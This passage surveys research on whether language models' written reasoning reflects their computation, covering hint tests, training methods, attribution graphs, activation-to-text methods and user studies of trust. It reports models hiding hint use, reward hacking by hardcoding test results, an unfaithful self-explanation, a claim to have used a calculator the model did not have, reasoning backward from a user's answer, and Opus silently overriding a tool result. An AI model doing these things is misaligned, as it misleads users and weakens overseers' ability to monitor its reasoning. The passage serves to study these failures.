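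METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that developers should ask whether a model's written reasoning contains enough information for their purpose, not whether it contains everything. METR regards the text as a scratchpad that helps the model with memory and planning, which is close to the stored-state view. Levy and colleagues warn against reading the text as an explanation, but METR expects that studying how models use the scratchpad can still be informative.

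### Tasks that need the text

If a model uses its written reasoning as a scratchpad, that reasoning should be most revealing when the model needs it to reach an answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues found evidence of this in 2025, but only in Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe repeated the experiment on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026). The experiment used simple hints, which gave a wrong answer in a tag beside the question, and complex hints, which gave a rule, such as an arithmetic expression, that the model had to work out to find the hinted answer.

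All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain. The rate of following a simple hint without mentioning it was between 3 percentage points (GPT-OSS-120B and a Nemotron model) and 38 points (GPT-5.5) above chance. With complex hints, this margin fell to around zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but it almost always showed its working in the text.

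A model might ignore a complex hint because it can't work out the answer, or because working it out openly makes the model less likely to use the result. Dhoot and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. They also found that models differ in which tasks they need to reason through in writing. Writing out the steps when multiplying large numbers raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. As models improve, they may need written reasoning for fewer tasks.

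Dhoot and colleagues tried five types of complex hint, and every model followed each type without mentioning it in at most 30% of cases. This held even for hints the model could work out without writing anything, so the need to write out the working does not fully explain why models mention hints. The researchers suspect that training has also made models write out their working by habit.

### Training for faithfulness

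Training can also make a model's written reasoning less open about what influenced its answer. Dhoot and colleagues gave simple hints to four published versions of OLMo-3 from successive stages of training. The version trained to imitate examples of reasoning followed hints most often but was also most open about doing so. It often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint gave a different one, and gave the hinted answer anyway. The next stage, which trained the model on comparisons of better and worse responses, reduced hint-following. But when the model did follow a hint, it more often constructed an argument for the hinted answer and presented the result as its own. The final stage reduced hint-following again without making the written reasoning more open. The study covers one family of models, so other training methods may have different effects.

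Jia and colleagues changed how training updates a model. In one experiment, they trained small models to do arithmetic with hints that were right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the models learned to follow the hints but seldom mentioned them. They mentioned the hints much more often in the most successful variant, where only the part of the calculation belonging to the chain of thought could directly change the models' parameters.

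They also trained models to repair computer code, rewarding them for passing a visible set of tests. The models learned to cheat by storing the expected results in a table instead of fixing the code. After ordinary training, the models almost never mentioned the table in their reasoning. With three of the four modified methods, they mentioned it much more often but still cheated.

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents REMUL, a method that rewards reasoning that other models can follow. One model, the speaker, writes a chain of thought and an answer. Three listener models then continue the reasoning from the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the text, without seeing the speaker's answer. The more often the listeners reach the speaker's answer, the more reward the speaker earns, whether or not that answer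 is correct. A separate round of training, which adjusts only the final answer, then improves accuracy.

The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four sets of reasoning problems. As in the 2023 tests, higher scores for cutting and mistakes mean the model depends more on its written reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy | Acknowledges hint | Cutting | Adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
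| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Reward for mentioning hints only | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Reward for agreement with listeners only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 0.73 |

Training a model to mention hints raised its score on the hint test by more than 12 points, but made it depend less on its written reasoning by both other measures. The model had learned to pass the test without becoming more faithful in general. REMUL slightly improved all three measures and accuracy. It raised the rate of acknowledging hints by 2.5 points, and about a third of the cases still failed.

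A speaker could get the listeners to agree by stating its answer first and justifying it afterwards. The higher score for cutting is evidence against this, since the model needed more of its text than before to reach the right answer. But agreement between models shows only that the text leads to the answer, and a clear argument for a conclusion the speaker had already reached would get the same reward.

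The results also illustrate a tension that Levy and colleagues describe. The same tokens have to store what the model needs for its next step and show a reader what it is doing, and the best text for one purpose may not suit the other. Rewarding agreement alone reduced accuracy by about 3 points. When Sivakumaran and colleagues combined the rewards for agreement and correctness into a single signal, the model improved little on either, so REMUL trains for them separately.

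## Graphs of what a language model computed, compared with what it says

Researchers can also try to extract a record of a model's reasoning from the numbers inside it, rather than rely on what it writes. An attribution graph is a diagram of which internal features influenced which others while the model processed one input. A feature is a pattern of activity that responds to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas or numbers that end in 6. Anthropic published two papers on this approach in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

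### How researchers make a graph

A language model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers process the information at each token. MLP layers are hard to interpret because each of their units takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers work with a more readable substitute:

1. They train a new component to imitate the MLP layers. The one for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at an average token.
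2. They run a prompt. Each active feature becomes a node, as do the tokens of the prompt and the likeliest next tokens. Wherever the imitation is inexact, an "error node" makes up the difference. The attention layers keep the pattern they had in the original model.
3. They calculate the edges. The influence of one feature on another is its activity multiplied by the strength of the connection between them.
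4. They prune the graph, removing whatever contributes little to the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes.
5. They read passages of text in which each remaining feature is active, give it a name, and merge features that play similar roles.

This example of step 3 uses invented figures. A "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of strength 0.4 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so the edge between them is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. A "capital" feature adds 0.9 and an error node adds 0.3, for a total of 2.0. The edges account for all of the "Austin" feature's input, but 15% of that input comes from the error node, which nobody can interpret.

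Error nodes make up for every difference between the substitute and the original model, so the corrected substitute always gives the original's answer on that prompt. The matching answer is therefore not evidence that the two reach it in the same way, and the researchers have to test that separately.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Haiku's graph for "36+59=" has separate paths for the rough size of the sum and for its last digit. In simplified form:

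```
about 36 + about 60      →  about 92    ─┐

├→  95
ends in 6 + ends in 9    →  ends in 5   ─┘
```

Like most people, Haiku has memorised the sums of single digits. One feature responds specifically to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives a sum ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which is the method children learn at school. But the graph for this longer conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, and shares only the step 6 + 9 with Haiku's account. In the graph, the tens digit comes from the rough size of the sum, and there is no sign of a carried 1.

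Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how Haiku learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add as training adjusted its internal numbers, and nothing forced the explanation to match the method. The school method it describes is valid but unfaithful, like the six steps printed for the shipping network.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by changing features and letting the original model finish the sum. When they suppressed the "ends in 6" features, Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed "ends in 9", Haiku answered 91, although using the remaining digit twice would have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12. The experiment therefore supports the separation of the two paths, but not the idea that Haiku uses the remaining digit twice.

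Even a good graph may not be the only good description of a computation. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes another model, Llama 3.1 8B, as adding with circular representations of numbers, which the model also uses to work out which month comes six months after August. Ameisen and colleagues discuss a related account and think their own features show essentially the same method, but they do not claim that their features divide up the computation in the simplest way.

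### Swapping Texas for California

Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". It could do this by first identifying the state or by having memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, and the graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". There is also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

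To test the Texas step, Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the same question with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found the features for California. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas question and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, swapping the state should not have produced the capital of California. The sentence "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" therefore accurately describes one route, but it leaves out the shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

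Graphs can also show how a suggested answer gets into written reasoning, whereas the hint tests show only that it had an effect. In one problem, Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said they had got 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which the graph showed it had got by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning changed to reach the new one. In an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Haiku working out the square root of 64, and Haiku reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

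In a third case, with no suggestion, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no calculation, but this is weaker evidence than the division by 5, because the graph might have missed one. The researchers also had a clear idea of what they would find in these problems, and an auditor with no particular suspicion would have a harder job.

### How much the graphs miss

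Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even those examples cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Without error nodes, the substitute only roughly matches the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested a substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model, excluding prompts that the model got wrong or answered with high confidence. The substitute's most likely next token matched the model's on about 50% of the remaining prompts. The average error in imitating the MLP layers was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

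Pruning a graph makes it easier to read but leaves more of the computation unexplained. A completeness score of 1 would mean that the visible nodes accounted for all the input to the important ones. One graph of how the 18-layer model completed an acronym scored 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the default 55, and 0.58 with 27.

Reading a graph also takes time. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. Anthropic says it takes a few hours, even for prompts of tens of words, and notes that the reasoning of modern models runs to thousands of words.

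These averages understate the importance of some gaps. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how Haiku identified that option. That step depends on which parts of the text the attention layers draw information from, and the method takes this attention pattern as given. A follow-up by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, adds explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

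Unusual input is another problem. When a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to those words. The graphs also show only active features, whereas MYCIN's history tree included failed rules. When another disguised request led Haiku to start giving dangerous instructions, the graph did not show why it had failed to refuse.

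#### Testing more than the best examples

Lindsey and colleagues had some freedom in how they ran tests like the successful swap from Texas to California. They usually changed a whole group of features at once, tried several ranges of layers, and reported the range with the largest effect. The way the software makes the change also guarantees some effects on other features, so they put most weight on the model's final output. They chose their labels and groups before seeing the test results.

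Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs more broadly by switching off one feature at a time and measuring the effect on later features. The graph's ranking of these influences agreed fairly well with the measured effects (a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement). In a separate test, they compared how the corrected substitute and the original model responded to a change. The responses were similar one layer after the change, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports comparable agreement in a related test on an image generator, using targets from its own case studies.

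A clear strength of these tests is that they check the graph's predictions against the original model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that the altered features belong to the substitute, but the answer "Sacramento" comes from the original model. If the graph misrepresented the original, its predictions would tend to fail.

### Naming the features

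Without names for its features, the graph for 36 + 59 would be a network of numbered nodes, and few readers could find the two paths in it. A person names a feature by looking at passages in which it is active, the tokens it makes more likely, and its neighbours in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

People also mislabel features, even in arithmetic. From text passages alone, the researchers took a feature for adding 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5, which would also respond to 7 + 8. They could correct the label because they could test the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. With the wrong label, a reader would think that Haiku had worked out the last digit one step earlier than it had. Nobody can test every case for a feature about refusals or medical symptoms, so similar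 mistakes there would be harder to find.

The same feature is also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. One example is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku has to predict the year, 1995. That year is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Someone who had seen the feature only in references might have named it "publication years", which would have fitted every example they had seen.

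Grouping features also involves judgment. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. A box labelled "say 'during'" would therefore contain several narrower features that a person had decided to treat as one. Grouping makes the diagram readable, but another person could group the features differently.

Automation can save work in interpreting these graphs, but it doesn't ensure that the labels are right. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) presents a way to group nodes with less human labour. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to a model that also takes images, but human experts still derive the final circuit. Researchers usually test an automatic label by checking whether it predicts when a feature will be active. Šekrst and Geld note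 that a label can pass this test by naming something that tends to occur alongside what the feature responds to, and then fail on different text.

### Describing internal states in sentences

Anthropic's announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that tools such as attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". It introduces a newer method that turns an internal state directly into English, without a graph. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the numbers representing the model's state at one token and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the numbers. The verbaliser earns more reward when the reconstruction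 is closer to the original.

They score the result against a system that always guesses the average state:

variance explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The versions for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used these sentences together with a graph. A user asked Opus to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The sentences suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and used it instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph confirmed this. Features for "ends in 91" were already active on the original problem, and they outcompeted features for "ends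 in 92" at the end. Some of the sentences also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as Opus noticing the discrepancy, not planning to deceive, but the features for 91 and 92 don't help check that interpretation.

The sentences often include invented details. For example, when given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that was not in the text. General themes were right more often than specific details, so the researchers recommend reading for themes and checking important findings by other means. Readers can check a claim about the text against the text, but claims about what the model believes or intends are much harder to check.

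Šekrst and Geld argue that the training encourages descriptions that identify an internal state, whether or not they explain it. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas. If the reconstructor recovered the same numbers from both, they would earn the same reward, although only the first shows how Texas fits into the question about the capital. A false account of what an internal state does could earn the same reward too, if the reconstructor recovered the right numbers from it.

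Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that a description's wording matters. When Opus was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the description of its internal state to one about a mouse, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to that state. This changed the rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such an edit can change a state that affects the output, but reply that it does not show whether the description is right about the state's role, as the Texas example illustrates.

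Further training does not reliably close this gap. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained verbalisers for the small open model Qwen3-8B. As training continued, the reconstructions improved, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method behind the model's answers to mathematics problems. A short final round of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions substantially more accurate about the text, but applying the same reward throughout training made them vague. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which such methods were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour, which is the kind of prediction someone needs to find out what would have changed a decision.

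*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activation oracles, models that answer direct questions about another model's internal state. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some, simple changes to a question's wording could shift the test scores by 10%, and the oracles confidently made things up. A question such as "Is the model being deceptive?" also gives the oracle material for a plausible answer.

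The verbaliser's descriptions cannot replace the graph for 36 + 59. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the verbaliser as a black box that reports what a state contains but cannot show the algorithm the model uses. A description might mention a number near 92, but it could not show how the graph's two paths combine.

### Whether a graph counts as a derivation

Each derived line in the record for parcel 417 is a statement that a reader can check against a rule. In an attribution graph, the nodes are amounts of activity and the edges are amounts of influence. There is no rule by which a given amount of activity at the Texas node justifies the answer "Austin". The reader has to supply the statement that Dallas is in Texas and the reason it supports that answer.

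An attribution graph is a partial causal record, meant to show how the model reached its answer. A person can use it to write a derivation such as "Dallas is in Texas, the capital of Texas is Austin, so the answer is Austin". Unlike the lines of a solver's certificate, the graph's steps need not be sound. A program could confirm that the edges into each node add up, but this would not separate good reasoning from bad, because the edges add up by construction, even in a graph for a wrong answer.

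The edges in an attribution graph would have the same values if every label were wrong or missing. But nobody could predict from numbered nodes alone that swapping one group for another would change "Austin" to "Sacramento". That prediction relied on the names "Texas" and "California", so the experiment tested the names as well as the edges. The labels are therefore part of the claim about what the model did, unlike the templates that retell the parcel record.

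Suppose a language model holds parcel 417, and a developer wants to know whether the sender's postcode influenced the decision. A graph might show a feature for the postcode promoting "hold", and the developer could test that link by suppressing the feature. If no such feature appears, the developer learns little, because the postcode could still have had an influence through attention or an error node. Lindsey and colleagues similarly warn that finding no problem in a safety audit is only slight evidence that there is none. A developer who already suspects the postcode can check more quickly by changing it on the form and running the model again, so a graph is most useful when nobody yet knows what to suspect.

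## Whether reasoning traces help readers judge an answer

Most people who use a language model see only its answer and perhaps some of its chain of thought, or reasoning trace. They have to decide from these whether to believe the answer. A trace can help even if it misrepresents the model's computation, because a reader who spots a false step has a reason to doubt the answer. But a trace can also make a wrong answer more convincing, so a useful experiment has to include wrong answers and count how often people accept them.

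### Ten law-school questions

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten logical reasoning questions in the style of the American law-school entrance test, with an AI assistant to consult. The researchers chose the questions so that the assistant got only five right. One group saw only the assistant's answers. A second saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to see the answer. A third saw the answer with a short summary of the trace. Afterwards, participants estimated how many questions they had got right.

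| What participants saw | Questions right | Own estimate | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Full trace, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |

All three groups did better than the assistant alone. Both kinds of reasoning raised trust without raising scores, and the full-trace group did significantly worse than the other two. Its members thought they had done as well as the others, so they overestimated their scores the most, by 2.4 questions on average.

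Participants also said how confident they were in each answer, which allows a stricter test of calibration. The Brier score is the average of

(confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. Someone who is 80% confident scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The groups averaged 0.29 with answers only, 0.34 with full traces and 0.30 with summaries, so in every group the average participant would have scored better by always saying 50%.

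The result for full traces has a serious weakness. The other two groups used GPT-5, whose full traces are not available, so Fernandes and colleagues took the traces from a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b. The two models did equally well on the questions, but the smaller one's traces may have been harder to follow. The full-trace group was also the only one with the button. The comparison between answers and summaries is more reliable because both groups used GPT-5. In that comparison, the summaries increased trust without improving performance.

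In the full-trace group, 35% of participants mostly took the assistant's answers, and 21% worked out their own answer first and then compared. In the summary group, 28% mostly took the assistant's answers and 29% worked out their own first. The researchers recommend getting people to reason for themselves before they see the model's reasoning. They used a button that delayed the answer to encourage something similar, but participants had already seen the trace by then.

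### Answers that readers could not check

People who can solve a problem themselves don't need an explanation to judge the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) therefore used science and mathematics problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited high school graduates who were unlikely to be able to solve them. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

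| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Responses rating it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results for traces are better than this conclusion suggests. People who saw the full trace accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as for people who saw arguments on both sides. Acceptance of wrong answers was seven percentage points lower with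 two-sided arguments, but each acceptance rate is based on roughly 100 judgments, so this drop could easily be due to chance.

The ratings suggest that confusing traces might have helped by warning people that an answer was wrong. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36% and judged 67% correctly. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong.

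This conflicts with the law-school experiment, in which full traces went with lower scores. One possible explanation is that one group had to solve problems while the other only had to judge answers. A long trace might distract people from solving a problem but still help people who can't solve it judge an answer. The traces also came from different models, so the two experiments cannot show whether the tasks or the models explain the conflict.

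### Planted errors

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested which flaws in reasoning people notice. Each of 800 participants saw a picture with a short description, a model's verdict on whether the situation was morally acceptable, and the reasoning for that verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

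| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreed with verdict (1 to 7) | Trusted the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice. Readers can see a contradiction in the text, but they can only notice an omission if they know which step should be there. The letter about parcel 417 has this problem, since nothing in it suggests that the flight mattered. People who missed a planted error trusted the system almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 against 3.23), while those who noticed one rated their trust at 1.99. Some participants may have considered a missing step too obvious to mention, which would make their failure to report it less worrying.

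AI checkers had the same difficulty. Six models found 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the omissions. A prompt specifically about omissions raised detection to 90% in one test, but the checker then also flagged half of the sound texts.

Park and colleagues also varied how certain the reasoning sounded, using words such as "might" or "definitely". Participants reported errors in 50% of the hedged texts, 47% of the neutral ones and 41% of the confident ones, but their trust hardly changed. These figures appear to include texts without errors, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms, but the drop was largest for texts with missing steps.

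*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that an explicit statement of certainty did affect trust. The 68 participants each judged six answers to factual questions, with reasoning that was either sound or flawed. Some of the reasoning ended with a sentence such as "I am confident in my reasoning", some with an expression of doubt, and some with neither. People accepted 96% of answers after a statement of certainty, 91% with neither and 84% after an expression of doubt. Flaws in the reasoning made a smaller difference, lowering acceptance from 94% to 86%. Each kind of ending appeared equally often with sound and flawed reasoning, so it gave readers no information about the reasoning's quality.

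Lower acceptance did not necessarily mean better judgment, though. In Sun and colleagues' example, the flawed reasoning puts Miami in California but still correctly concludes that Miami is not on the West Coast. A reader could reject that reasoning and still be right to accept the answer. The experiment also compared showing the reasoning immediately, after a delay or on request. It found no significant difference, but with only 22 or 23 people in each group, it could have missed one.

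### Plans, subproblems and plain steps

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of writing out reasoning. They asked 50 people to find planted errors in solutions to arithmetic, logic and factual problems, and later to choose their favourite format. A false alarm means reporting an error in a correct solution.

| Format | Favourite | False alarms | Planted errors located | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) |
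|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| Majority choice from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |

Plain steps did best on both error measures, but slightly more people chose the plan as their favourite (13 votes to 11). People's opinions differed more from the error results when they were asked which format best supports critical evaluation. Sixteen chose subproblems, which had the most false alarms, and only six chose plain steps.

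Each format received at most 50 judgments in the error task, split between correct and flawed solutions. A few different answers would change the percentages considerably, and the gap between plain steps and subproblems in locating errors probably reflects only one or two people's answers. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could apply what they learned from one format to the next. For the factual problems, the researchers planted errors only in the subproblem and template formats, so the test differed somewhat between formats. Lim and colleagues have some evidence that plain steps are the best format, but stronger evidence that extra structure doesn't guarantee better checking.

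### Sentences, pseudo-code and diagrams

All six of those formats are prose. The other experiments described so far also compare only lengths, structures or wordings of prose, so none of them can show whether readers would do better with symbols. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They assigned 125 university students to one of four displays of solutions to school mathematics problems. One display was ordinary text. The other three were interactive, with a summary of the problem, colour-coded quantities and buttons for moving through the steps. Of these, one presented the steps as text, one as pseudo-code (simplified program code) and one as a diagram with arrows between quantities.

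| Display | Correct judgments | Wrong step located | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive displays significantly improved accuracy over ordinary text, but they did not differ significantly. The benefit may therefore have come more from the colours, summaries and buttons than from replacing sentences with symbols. This would fit the ontology experiments, in which trees and texts led to similar scores. It may also explain the apparent conflict with Lim and colleagues, who found no general benefit from structure. Their formats changed the text, while Zhou and colleagues kept the same steps and added tools for inspecting them.

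Nine of the ten solutions that each student saw contained an error, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. A display that only made students more suspicious would have raised their scores. The figures for locating the wrong step are better evidence of careful checking, because suspicion alone doesn't reveal where the error is. But with only one correct solution per student, the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms, which were the main problem with plans and subproblems.

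A display can also make a trace easier to follow without helping readers judge the answer. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) used a language model to divide traces from DeepSeek-R1 into phases, such as exploring and checking, and summarise each phase. Eighteen people tried the raw text and two interactive displays, one with nested blocks and one with a timeline. They described the model's strategy better with either display (a median score of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1 for the raw text) and tended to find the task easier. One participant compared the raw trace to "a book without chapters", and all but one of the participants preferred a display.

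But 17 of the 18 judged the answer correctly with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were so easy that a better display could hardly improve on this. Testing whether understanding a trace better leads to better judgments would require harder problems and more wrong answers.

### Guessing which step mattered

Readers may also want to know how the model got from one step to the next. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell from a trace which earlier sentence influenced a later one. They removed one earlier sentence at a time, had the model rewrite the later one, and counted the removed sentence as an influence if the later sentence's meaning changed. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, in each of which they had to pick the one sentence out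 of four that had influenced a later sentence. They chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%.

In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that influenced this one was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A sentence that repeats the distance is the more obvious choice, but removing it made no difference, presumably because the question also gives the distance.

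The low score shows that people can't reliably infer causes from the argument. It doesn't show that they misunderstand it, because a reader who picks the sentence with the distance has correctly identified the logical premise. The record for parcel 417 avoids this difficulty because the premises listed beside each step are the ones the program used.

### One text for the model and another for the reader

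In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked whether the traces that are best for training a model are also the easiest for people to follow. They trained four small models to answer questions about when events happened, using four kinds of reasoning: raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, and correct traces that a program generated by picking out the relevant facts. Raw traces led to the most accurate answers in three of the four models, and the program's traces did worse than the summaries and explanations.

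People's ratings were almost the reverse. Twenty-five people rated each kind of reasoning on five examples. The program's traces scored 4.84 out of 5 for whether people could follow each step without confusion, compared with 4.54 for summaries, 4.28 for explanations and 3.46 for raw traces. Raw traces also scored 4.65 for mental demand, compared with 2.31 for the program's traces. The program's traces are the closest thing to a derivation record in these experiments, but they show how an answer follows from the facts, not what a model computed.

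Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces only to improve a model's performance, and should produce explanations for users separately. The ratings support this conclusion as far as readability is concerned, but they don't show that raw traces are useless for catching mistakes. In the engineering-exam experiment, people who saw such traces judged answers as accurately as any other group.

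Separating the two texts also makes it easier to give readers a satisfying account of reasoning that never happened. In the same experiment, people rated the one-sided arguments highest for helping them understand how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written those arguments afterwards.

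## Language models that translate questions into logic and retell proofs

An explanation written separately for the reader is less likely to mislead if it retells reasoning that actually took place. One design aims for this by moving the reasoning out of the language model. The model translates a question into formal statements, a solver derives the answer from them, and the model explains the derivation in words. The solver's record is exact, but the model can make mistakes in either translation.

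### One question and two planted errors

Suppose the sender of parcel 418 writes that it contains a lithium battery, has no certificate and is going by lorry, and asks whether the company will hold it. A language model has already translated the company's three rules into logic. It now adds the facts from the message:

```
A.  dangerous_goods(P)     if  contains(P, lithium_battery)
B.  needs_certificate(P)   if  dangerous_goods(P) and travels_by(P, air)
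C.  hold(P)                if  needs_certificate(P) and not on_file(certificate, P)

1.  contains(parcel418, lithium_battery)
2.  travels_by(parcel418, lorry)

Question: hold(parcel418)?
```

This solver treats anything it cannot derive as false. It derives that the parcel counts as dangerous goods, but rule B doesn't apply because the parcel isn't travelling by air. The parcel therefore needs no certificate, rule C doesn't apply either, and the answer is no. The model replies:

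> No, we won't hold it. Parcels with lithium batteries need a certificate only if they travel by air.

Now plant an error on the way in. The model leaves the flight out of rule B, so that all dangerous goods need a certificate. The solver produces this record:

```
3.  dangerous_goods(parcel418)      rule A, from 1
4.  needs_certificate(parcel418)    rule B, from 3
5.  hold(parcel418)                 rule C, from 4, with no certificate on file
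```

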